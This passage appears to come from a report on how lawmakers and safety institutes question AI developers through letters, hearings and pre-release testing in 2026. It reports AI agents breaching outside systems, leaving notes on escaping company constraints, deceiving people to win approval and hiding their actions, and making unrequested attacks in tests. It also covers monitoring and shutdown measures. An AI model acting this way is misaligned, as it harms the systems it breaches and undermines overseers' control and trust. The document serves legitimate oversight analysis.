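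The senators also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed. That figure is easy to supply, but it does not measure security, and a company could lower it by dismissing people who had done nothing wrong.

None of the nine companies seems to have published a reply. They may have answered in confidence, which would be sensible for details of how they guard their weights. But Banks was still looking for similar information months later. In an August letter to the Treasury Secretary, published by his office as *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), he asked how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models. In October, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he urged the Pentagon to find out from developers which assets they considered most sensitive and how they controlled employees'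 access. Any answers he received in the spring may have lacked detail, or he may have wanted somebody with more leverage to ask.

### The letters after the Hugging Face break-in

Legislators from both parties wrote letters in response to the July incidents. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter dated 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Some legislators wrote to the administration instead, as in the August letter from Sen. Schiff's office (2026) about access to advanced models.

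| Sender, 2026 | Recipient | Request | Deadline | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grassley and Banks | Nine companies | 9 questions | 26 May | No published reply known |
| 29 House Democrats | OpenAI | 23 questions and the logs | 24 August | Partial reply on 31 August, no logs |
| 22 House Democrats | Anthropic | 17 questions and the logs | 24 August | Partial reply on 24 August, no logs |
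| Senator Josh Hawley | OpenAI | 16 questions and documents | 1 October | OpenAI pointed to its published report |

*Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office, links to the original letters, both replies and Casar's responses to them, so readers can check whether his complaints are fair.

OpenAI told the members that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It said it would more closely monitor the steps its systems take and the tools they use, and that it had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) noted that the company had already described the shutdown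 work publicly. Casar (2026) quoted a more revealing footnote, which referred to "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" that OpenAI neither described nor counted.

According to Casar's (2026) summary of Anthropic's reply, the earliest of the company's three incidents happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about the Hugging Face attack. Casar concluded that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic would otherwise have caught the incidents.

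Neither company released its logs or told the members how often, in the past year, a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised limits, or how many of those incidents it had disclosed to anyone. The members had asked both companies for these figures in almost the same words, so the omissions are directly comparable. They did not ask Google, Meta or xAI, so if any of those companies had kept an incident private, it did not have to answer the question.

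The drafting was partly to blame for the gaps. The 23 questions to OpenAI contained another 33 lettered parts, which gave the company many easy ones to answer. The members also asked both companies to commit to guardrails that would "guarantee" no recurrence. No engineer could honestly promise that, and Casar reported that neither company addressed it in its reply. The members could have sent a shorter letter that marked five questions as essential, and left the rest for a briefing.

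Casar called both replies insufficient on 2 September and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed nine points that OpenAI had still not answered. The next letters came from people with more authority. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked for a list of all containment incidents, due by 24 September. This request is much narrower and harder to answer with a general account of safety work.

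### Asking what a company believes and asking what happened

In a letter that Rep. Casar's office (2026) published, House Democrats asked OpenAI whether it believed it had "now identified every unauthorized action these models took" in this and other evaluations (question 18). They also asked whether any model had left "instructions, notes, code, or other artifacts" in OpenAI's systems for later models to find (question 15). Reuters had reported that an agent left notes on how agents could free themselves from the company's internal constraints.

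| Reply | "Do you believe you have found everything?" | "Did a model leave notes for later ones?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The company is confident, perhaps wrongly | It happened, and the next questions are where, when and what the company did |
| No | A gap exists, of unknown size | A single note found later would prove the answer false |
| We don't know | The company has no view | The company has not searched, or cannot |

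In September, Casar listed question 18 among those OpenAI had not answered, and noted that METR had left open whether the attack was part of a broader pattern. He did not list question 15, but his list was partial, so the omission does not show that OpenAI fully answered it.

In question 15, the members asked about actions "intended to undermine" OpenAI's control. A careful lawyer could answer no, because nobody can establish what a model intends. They also asked only about instances OpenAI was "aware of", which excludes anything it had not looked for. It would have been safer to ask for the notes first and argue about intent afterwards.

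Question 18 needs more work. To their credit, the members also asked on what basis OpenAI could assure them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered, but a company can meet that with a paragraph about its thorough review. A stronger version would read:

> For each model named in your answer to question 2, state how many training, evaluation and internal runs took place between 1 January and 10 August 2026. State how many of those runs you have searched for actions outside the permitted environment, how you searched them, and which have missing or incomplete logs. List every such action you found, with its date, the system affected and the date you told that system's owner. State what share of known or planted violations your search method caught when you tested it. If a figure is zero, write zero. If you do not have a figure, say when you will have it.

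The answer then gives the scope of each number. Anthropic had told the public that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, but Casar still had to ask which period, models and types of test those runs covered. The share of violations the search catches matters as much, because dividing the number found by that share gives the likely total. Three incidents suggest a total of about six if the search catches half of all violations, or 15 if it catches a fifth. With so few incidents, these are rough estimates. A full answer would show how thoroughly the company had searched, though it could not prove that the company had found every incident.

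Asking companies what they believe is still occasionally worthwhile. Grassley and Banks asked whether each company believed it could "robustly secure" its weights from Chinese attackers. A "no" would be an important admission, and a confident "yes" could embarrass the company if its weights were later stolen. But each company can decide for itself what "robustly" means. It would be better to ask when outsiders last tried to steal the weights in an authorised test, and how far they got.

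The members handled a claim about what models believed better in their letter to Anthropic, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) also published. The company had classed its incidents as operational failures, not alignment failures, because it said the models believed their internet access was simulated. The members asked what evidence besides the models' stated reasoning supported this claim, and cited Anthropic's earlier finding that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour.

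According to Casar, the reply mentioned follow-up experiments but gave few details of their results. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that the environment had contained clear evidence that it was the real internet, and that the model's actions were consistent with it knowing this. When researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic released the transcript. The letter may not have prompted this work, but the members had identified the weak point in the company's account.

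### Evasions and how to follow them up

A company that doesn't want to say what it did can describe what its policy requires instead. The House Democrats tried to prevent this when they asked OpenAI about its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. They asked what risk level the company had assigned to the models in the incident, who assigned it and when, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test. OpenAI can't answer those questions by quoting the framework. If a company responds that way, the questioner can ask for the dated record of the decision and the name of the person who approved it.

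A company can also refer the questioner to something it has already published. When Hawley and another senator demanded information in September, OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company had investigated extensively and "published a detailed report", according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). The report may well contain some of the answers. The senators' staff can ask for the page that answers each question, and for a direct answer where no page does.

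Promises of a later report are harder to judge because they are often honest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted a week after its reply to Congress, said an in-depth analysis was under way, and the later assessment did change what was known. Casar asked whether the company would publish a full timeline, its experimental results and METR's findings, and "By what date?" He could also have asked for the facts already established, which did not need to wait for the analysis.

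Companies sometimes have good reason to keep material confidential, because logs of an attack can contain working methods of intrusion, passwords and the victims' data. The House Democrats made it easier for the companies to refuse by demanding that they release their logs to the public. In a second request, they would do better to ask for a list of everything withheld, with a reason for each item, and offer to have cleared staff read the logs in a secure room. An independent reviewer can also help if the government sets the scope. Casar complained that METR's reviewers had six days of supervised access to OpenAI's material and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using message boards since May.

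Developers can answer questions about present facts with future plans. The members asked when OpenAI could have halted the attack and what that would have required, but the most widely reported part of the reply concerned a shutdown system that did not yet exist. Under the current arrangement, according to The Next Web, an automated alert pages staff, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The follow-up question is how long it took to stop everything in the most recent real case or drill.

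Developers sometimes answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. In 2024 a group of senators asked OpenAI about ways of penalising former employees who spoke out, including excluding them from opportunities to sell their shares. OpenAI repeated that it did not cancel their equity, but did not address sales. The best response is to resend the original question word for word and ask for a yes or no. The senators' letter, published by Sen. Schatz's office, already included a yes-or-no question about whether OpenAI would commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model to test before release.

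Casar sent his follow-ups two days after OpenAI's reply and nine days after Anthropic's. If the second reply is no better than the first, a sender who cannot compel an answer can only publish the gaps and hope that someone with that power pursues them. Hawley's letter to OpenAI came a week after Casar's, though nothing shows that Casar's letter prompted it.

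## Holding a public hearing

After OpenAI and Anthropic skipped the hardest questions in the House Democrats' letters of August 2026, Greg Casar could only write again. At a hearing, a legislator can repeat a question immediately and in public, and rival companies answer the same question within minutes of each other. Letters are still better for collecting figures, because a witness can truthfully say they don't have the number to hand.

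Some committees question witnesses under oath. A witness who knowingly swears to a false fact risks prosecution for perjury, but an oath does little to stop witnesses from misleading a committee through opinions, forecasts and answers of "I don't know", which make up much of any discussion of catastrophic risk. Commons committees can take evidence on oath but seldom do, though Parliament can treat misleading evidence as contempt even if it is unsworn. Former employees may care more about legal protection. Parliamentary privilege stops a company from suing them in a British court over what they tell a Commons committee, even if they signed a confidentiality agreement, but an American court might not respect that privilege.

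The US Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 showed how easily a questioner can let a witness avoid a question about catastrophic risk. Sam Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman talked about jobs. Marcus, unsure whether the rules allowed it, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear, as Raw Story's *OpenAI CEO reveals his biggest fear to Senate panel* recounts. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen "in a lot of different ways". Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of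 extinction from AI.

### Getting the companies to attend

Three legislatures questioned frontier developers in public within nine days in October 2026.

| Hearing | How the companies came | Who spoke for them | Other witnesses and order |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Council, 5 October | Meta agreed, and three others followed after a subpoena threat | Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team; Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations; policy directors from Google and Meta | 14 panels scheduled, with dozens of speakers, including former employees |
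| Australian joint select committee on AI, Sydney, 6 October | OpenAI's chief executive declined and sent a senior colleague | Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer; Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards; executives from Microsoft and Google | Arts and media organisations, at hearings spread over several days |
| Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, London, 13 October | All four accepted published invitations | Regional or global policy heads from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta; a senior director from Google DeepMind | Former employees, then companies, then officials |

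In New York, council speaker Julie Menin convened a "Committee of the Whole", a rare hearing before the full council. She said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to a CNBC report in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 29 September those three and Meta had agreed to testify under oath, and that the council had subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business.

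SpaceX replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Menin called this a "direct violation of the subpoena" and said the council would go to court. The threat had worked on three companies that preferred to avoid a public fight, but not on SpaceX, which was willing to have one. Even a successful lawsuit would come too late for the council to question SpaceX alongside the other companies and compare their answers. A chair in this position can still read the questions for the absent company into the record and publish them with a deadline for written answers.

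The British committee published its letters to the four companies on 22 September. They were formally invitations, although newspapers called them a summons. The companies had a week to say whether they would come, and LBC reported that the committee also wanted written answers before the session. Publishing the letters meant that any refusal would be public, and all four companies have business in Britain to protect.

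The Australian committee's grievance concerned something that had already happened. Less than two weeks before the hearing, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached government websites. Altman declined to appear, and Kwon flew in from the United States instead. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* read Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI wanted to repair the relationship, but noted that Altman would have drawn more coverage. Kwon was probably a good choice for finding out what had happened, because he could explain the company's decisions and admit that some were wrong.

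### Sydney: questions about one breach

Kwon began by apologizing. On 18 June, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, one of its agents had obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly listed address. The company said its agent had not accessed any personal health records.

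Committee members asked why it had taken so long. Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". They also asked why nobody had gone straight to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes his answer that staff had seen "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts. He told the member who asked, "In retrospect, we should have done what you're suggesting."

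In his most important admission, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. A government that relies on its own defences to notice such an intrusion therefore needs a rule requiring the developer to report it. Kwon said OpenAI would support compulsory disclosure, which Australia was already considering.

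OpenAI's August reply to the House Democrats had a footnote about unspecified activities in May and June, though nothing shows that it referred to this breach. The Australians learned much more by asking about a single known event than the Americans had with their long list of questions. But the Australians had an advantage, because OpenAI had already apologised publicly and sent Kwon to apologise again.

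Kwon was less informative about incidents that might not yet have been found. He said OpenAI had found none on Australian websites beyond those already public and was reviewing tests back to November 2025. The company had already warned more than 100 organisations worldwide. The week before, it had described a review of about 50 petabytes of data that used some 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. Those figures measure the effort put into the review but not how many breaches it missed.

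The same goes for Anthropic. Orr said the company had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for similar breaches of Australian government sites, and added, "We haven't found anything like this and we have looked." That search was far larger than the one the company reported in the summer.

Kwon did offer some evidence that OpenAI had changed. He said it now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet, and had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. But one prompt warning in the week before a hearing is weak evidence of change. He also said that alignment work now took a "low double-digit percentage" of OpenAI's computing power. An obvious follow-up question is whether that figure includes the computing power used to review old incidents.

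### London: why the order of panels mattered

The British committee planned three one-hour panels, according to the programme in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). At two o'clock it would hear Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and three other researchers: Steven Adler, Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving. The companies would follow at three. Henry de Zoete, director of AISI, would appear at four with Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones from the business department.

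Because the former employees gave evidence first, MPs could put it to the companies "immediately", as the committee's own account, UK Parliament's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), says they did. If the companies had gone first, they could have described their safety procedures before an insider had disputed them, and MPs would have had to write to them afterwards about the insiders' evidence. The first panel also gave MPs an hour of explanation from people who had worked on the technology, which most legislators need before they can follow up a technical answer.

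But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, two years before the incidents of the summer, so he could speak about how the company makes decisions but had no direct knowledge of the models involved. He had also testified in New York eight days earlier, which suggests that legislatures are drawing on a small group of witnesses. After the first panel finished, nobody on it could correct the companies. A committee could recall one former employee for ten minutes at the end, or have an independent engineer pass notes to the chair.

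The company panel disagreed most sharply about whether rules should be mandatory. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said they should be and that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to the Argentine news site Infobae. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted an international convention and some mandatory requirements, starting with incident reporting. When an MP asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, he replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors.

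Neither Larter nor Sherman said no, so the record shows only that their companies withheld support, not that they were opposed. The MPs learned more from these two than from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already called for regulation, and a company risks little by accepting "mandatory rules" before anyone has written them. Larter's and Sherman's reluctance became obvious only because all four witnesses had to answer in turn. Eight days earlier in New York, Alice Friend of Google had supported a "comprehensive" federal framework. Google's positions at the two hearings may be closer than they seem, since a company that tells a city council it wants federal rules may also hope to avoid city ones. A committee with both transcripts could ask Google which binding rule it would accept in Britain.

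The session produced positions rather than facts partly because of the questions the committee had published beforehand. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) gives examples, such as what prevents competition from producing "a race to the bottom in safety" and which international requirements should be mandatory. Infobae adds that the letters contained ten questions, including some on AISI's access to models and training data and on the personal liability of executives who approve a release. Most of the examples invite a policy witness to state a policy. To find out what had happened inside the companies, the committee also needed to ask about particular models and dates.

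The hearing did bring out some facts, including why OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its internal safety tests. "It didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," Duff Gordon said, in LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. He offered the decision as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. It does show that the company can cancel a launch, but also that it had trained a model that fell short of its own standard. An MP might have asked whether staff were still using the model.

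Booth-Smith's reassurance, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe," did not cover models that Anthropic was still testing or using only in-house. He also said Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and accepted that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The same afternoon, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said he gave this more weight than any other possible misuse of AI, though it had not happened yet.

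The order of panels was most useful between the second and the third. The Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that Duff Gordon and Booth-Smith had told MPs how their companies would respond if AISI or the intelligence services warned that a model was dangerous. OpenAI would investigate at once and could halt training or release, while Anthropic would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that their companies could not always switch off a model hosted by another company. This partly answers Menin's question, raised before the New York hearing, about how a "kill switch" would work.

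Then de Zoete explained that AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, and cannot stop a release it considers dangerous. Anthropic had promised to act on convincing evidence from AISI, but because AISI gives no verdicts, the company decides what is convincing. If the officials had testified first, MPs would have had to spot this problem themselves while the companies were speaking. Even with the companies going first, MPs needed to recall Booth-Smith to ask him about it.

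MPs asked Little whether the whole regime was voluntary, and she replied that for the moment it was. This was already clear from the law, but a minister can hardly call the arrangements binding now that the head of the Cabinet Office has told Parliament otherwise. She and her colleagues could not say what the government would do next, and the committee's chairman, Liam Byrne, complained that it had "still not decided how or when it will act". Only a minister can commit to changing a policy, and no minister was on the programme.

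Byrne told Wired that the session was meant to expose the differences between the companies and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. A chair who starts with a conclusion may stop asking questions once he has a usable quotation. Still, the split between the companies and Little's answer do not depend on his motives. His committee also kept the inquiry open to return to unanswered questions and check whether companies kept their promises, which is a good remedy for the usual lack of follow-up after a hearing.

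### Is a probability of catastrophe worth demanding?

In New York, Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer, answering for OpenAI, said she didn't know and added, "I also don't think it matters whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%". She said none of those levels was remotely acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called the response "flippant at best". Menin later concluded that none of the four companies could put a number on the risk.

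There was a case for asking for a figure, because some insiders have given one publicly and a refusal to do so under oath is at least worth recording. Less than a month earlier, Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and his colleague Graham was on the panel. A councillor could have asked Graham whether Anthropic thought Hubinger was wrong. Hubinger had also written that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A questioner can ask more about that statement, which LBC quoted, than about his percentage, including what is missing from the plan and how many people are working on it.

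The number itself would have been nearly worthless, because Menin did not say which catastrophe she meant, over what period, or whether she was asking about one company's models or every company's. Jacob Coxon told the same hearing that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI, which could end in extinction. His estimate is not comparable with Hubinger's, which was for the death of all humans. Nuclear regulators use probabilities of serious accidents that engineers calculate from the recorded failures of pumps, valves and people, but nobody has comparable records for superintelligence.

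Dwyer was also partly right that the exact figure doesn't matter. If 1% is already far too high, then 1% and 20% lead to the same decision, which is not to build the system. But the two halves of her answer don't fit together comfortably. She said that a 1% risk would be unacceptable and that she did not know what the risk was, so she could not have told the council that it was acceptable. She then supplied a standard that the council could have used. OpenAI, she said, should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin went back to the percentage, but these questions would have been better:

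- Before you started training your newest model, who wrote the case that people could keep it under control, and may our advisers read it?
- Which test result would make you stop training, and how close has any model come?
- Have you ever asked your own researchers to estimate the risk, and what range did they give?
- How likely is it that one of your agents will enter an outside system without permission in the next twelve months?

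The first two questions are about documents and decisions, so an evasive answer is easier to recognise. The third is about estimates that already exist, so a policy witness does not have to invent one on the spot. The fourth requires a number, but for an event that everyone can check within a year. If a company answers 5% and then discloses a break-in the following spring, lawmakers have some reason to doubt its forecasts about larger risks, though one miss is weak evidence.

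### Policy staff and lost time

Menin also asked the companies who would be liable if a model caused serious financial harm or a death. Friend repeated a line Google has used before, "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". That does not settle whether the developer, the user or nobody would be liable. Another question was about researchers OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan reported in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason. Dwyer then said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation.

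She may well have been telling the truth. Policy staff can testify honestly under oath without revealing anything damaging because they did not witness the events in question. The invitation should therefore ask for the person who made a particular decision, such as approving the test that went wrong. A technical witness isn't enough if lawmakers ask only general questions. Graham's team studies the dangerous capabilities of Anthropic's models, but the remarks KSAT reported from him were about "smart regulation" and the need to work relentlessly to reduce risks.

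Even if the council sat for seven hours, fourteen panels in one day would get only half an hour each, and that time had to be divided among ten bills. The committee in Sydney was also hearing from musicians and publishers who feared that AI companies would use their work without paying. The British committee gave four companies one hour in total. If MPs had used none of that hour and each company had answered all ten of the committee's questions aloud, each answer could have lasted 90 seconds.

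Company statements about their commitment to safety and politicians' opening remarks take up much of the remaining time. In New York this was especially wasteful because OpenAI had already sent the council a letter about its testing and monitoring. A chair can take the companies' statements in writing and start the questioning with whatever they left out. Giving each member a single block of ten minutes also helps, since two minutes is too short to pursue an evasive answer. Before closing, the chair can read out every question that a witness could not answer, with the company's name and its deadline to reply.

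## Testing models before release

When Lord Booth-Smith told MPs in October 2026 that Anthropic thought its deployed models were safe, the committee could do little more than record the answer. A government laboratory can check such a claim by testing the model. If a company says its safeguards stop people from getting help with a weapon, testers can spend a week trying to get that help and count how often they succeed. Testing is therefore another way to question a developer, and it depends less on how the developer words its answers. Tests can measure what a model does in a particular laboratory, but they can't show whether managers overruled the safety team or how soon the next model will arrive.

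### From the agreement to the published result

Neither AISI nor its American counterpart can require a company to hand over a model, so they have to negotiate access before testing one. A good agreement specifies which models the company will provide, how long before release, who sees the results and what the testers may publish. Timing is especially important because a company that delivers a model two days before launch will probably leave any problems the testers find to be fixed later.

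The same model can look safe or dangerous depending on what the testers receive.

| Access | What testers can learn | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| The model as customers will get it | Whether the safeguards withstand a determined user | Taking the company's word for its safeguards |
| A version with safeguards switched off | What the model is able to do | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
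| Tools, passwords and an internet connection | How the model behaves as an agent | Judging an agent by its conversation |
| Full logs, including the model's written reasoning | Why a run failed, and whether the model suspected a test | Counting a technical fault as a safe result |
| Permission to retrain the model | Whether it was holding back | Accepting a deliberately poor score |
| The version that staff use in-house | What the company's best system can do | Testing a weaker product |

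AISI's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model before giving it complex tasks, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. These tests are useful because users find ways around safeguards and thieves may steal the weights. But a developer can fairly object that the tested version isn't available to the public, so a government needs results for both versions, clearly labelled.

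The testers should choose the tasks and keep some of them secret, since a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares model-written laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology with the work of PhD-level experts. For loss of control, AISI tests models on simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers, and on the more basic skills that both would require. A high score means that a model could do something dangerous, but is weak evidence about whether it would.

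AISI shares what it finds with the developer. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, from May 2026, reports that AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix such problems and then "report something back to us". Telling the company privately gives it time to fix a weakness before criminals learn of it, but outsiders may never learn which weaknesses remained when the model was released. An institute could ask for a written reply to each finding and publish the number still unresolved at release, without describing any of them.

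Ministers and the public may learn of the results within days or not at all. AISI released its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model. By 15 April 2026, ministers were using them in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) to warn companies that attacks would soon take much less skill. Three months earlier, an MP had asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested. Confidentiality makes sense before a company announces a product, but after the launch it mainly protects any company that refused to take part.

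### AISI

AISI took over from Rishi Sunak's taskforce in November 2023 as part of the British technology department. By April 2024, many developers had still not given it their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures. Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, some before release and some after.

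By May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had about 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. According to The Indian Express, it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. When ministers gave it its present name in February 2025, they added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office and promised to scrutinise models from any country (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and inspiring similar bodies in ten other countries.

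The AI Security Institute's (AISI) most important results in 2026 concern cyberattacks. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview continued the improvement on "capture-the-flag" challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles, and did significantly better on simulated attacks with many steps. The simulation results are more worrying because a real intruder has to chain many small successes together. AISI had earlier found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

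AISI also measured how often agents went beyond their instructions, in 122 tests run between 25 and 28 July. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the tests (about 8%), by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tests were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 14%. The agents had internet access and reduced safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary customer use. Some agents reached real systems outside the test, although AISI identified no harm. A government that tests agents therefore takes on some of the risk it is trying to measure, and it needs containment at least as good as it expects from the companies.

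In one exercise, Mythos deceived people to get its actions approved and then tried to hide what it had done. Researchers halted the exercise after about an hour. According to Eastern Eye, AISI said this was the first time it had seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without prompting.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web reported that the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may score low on this measure because it stays within its task or because it tries to attack and fails, so the rise may show growing skill more than growing disobedience. Testers would have to count attempts as well to distinguish the two.

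The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test open-weight models without anyone's permission, because anyone can download them. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. So when AISI finds a dangerous cyber skill in a closed American model, ministers may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with the same skill and remove its safeguards.

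Henry de Zoete told MPs on 13 October that AISI neither certifies nor blocks models. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, had already complained in a Commons exchange on Westminster Brief that its pre-release analysis "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images". Her complaint implies that testing should stop bad products, which AISI has no power to do. Moreover, the results published in 2026 concern weapons, hacking and autonomy, so a model could pass all of those tests and still produce abusive images.

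If AISI certified models, a company could cite the certificate in court after an accident, and AISI would have its own reputation to defend whenever a model it had approved failed. Without certification, however, a minister who receives an alarming test result has to decide what it means, usually a few days before launch. AISI could help without certifying models by telling ministers in advance which results would lead it to advise against release.

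### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, signed the four-page letter of 29 November 2026, according to the AI Security Institute. Besides the warning about oversight that Andy Burnham read to MPs, they wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". For substantially more capable systems, "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate", as quoted by The Straits Times. A developer who claims the techniques will work therefore has to supply the evidence, though the directors did not predict that they will fail.

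According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI based the warning on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August 2026 Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents to do nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. AISI acknowledged that progress could slow because of shortages of computing power and training data, or because models have difficulty interpreting ambiguous results.

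Much of that evidence came from the developers' own estimates. AISI can measure a model's hacking ability in its laboratory, but not how much of a company's research the model does. AISI, the government's main independent check on developers, therefore had to rely partly on those developers for evidence about recursive self-improvement. Officials could ask for the underlying records, such as those showing how much computing power agents used for research and how often staff rejected the agents' work.

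### CAISI

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency known for measurement rather than enforcement. In August 2024 it announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The job of guarding against foreign regulation may make it awkward for the institute to publish a result that a foreign regulator could use against an American company. The institute's name changed again in October 2026, and that month the administration also planned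 to move three of the institute's officials to the White House.

CAISI's budget of about $10 million is an eighth of AISI's and no bigger than in 2024, when models could do far less and there were fewer of them to test. But CAISI belongs to the government with legal authority over most frontier developers, an advantage that more funding could not give AISI. CAISI's parent department used that authority in June 2026.

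### The American interventions of 2026

Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", sets out the voluntary review that the Trump administration chose over formal oversight. A company could decline the review, and completing it did not guarantee that a model would be free from later restrictions.

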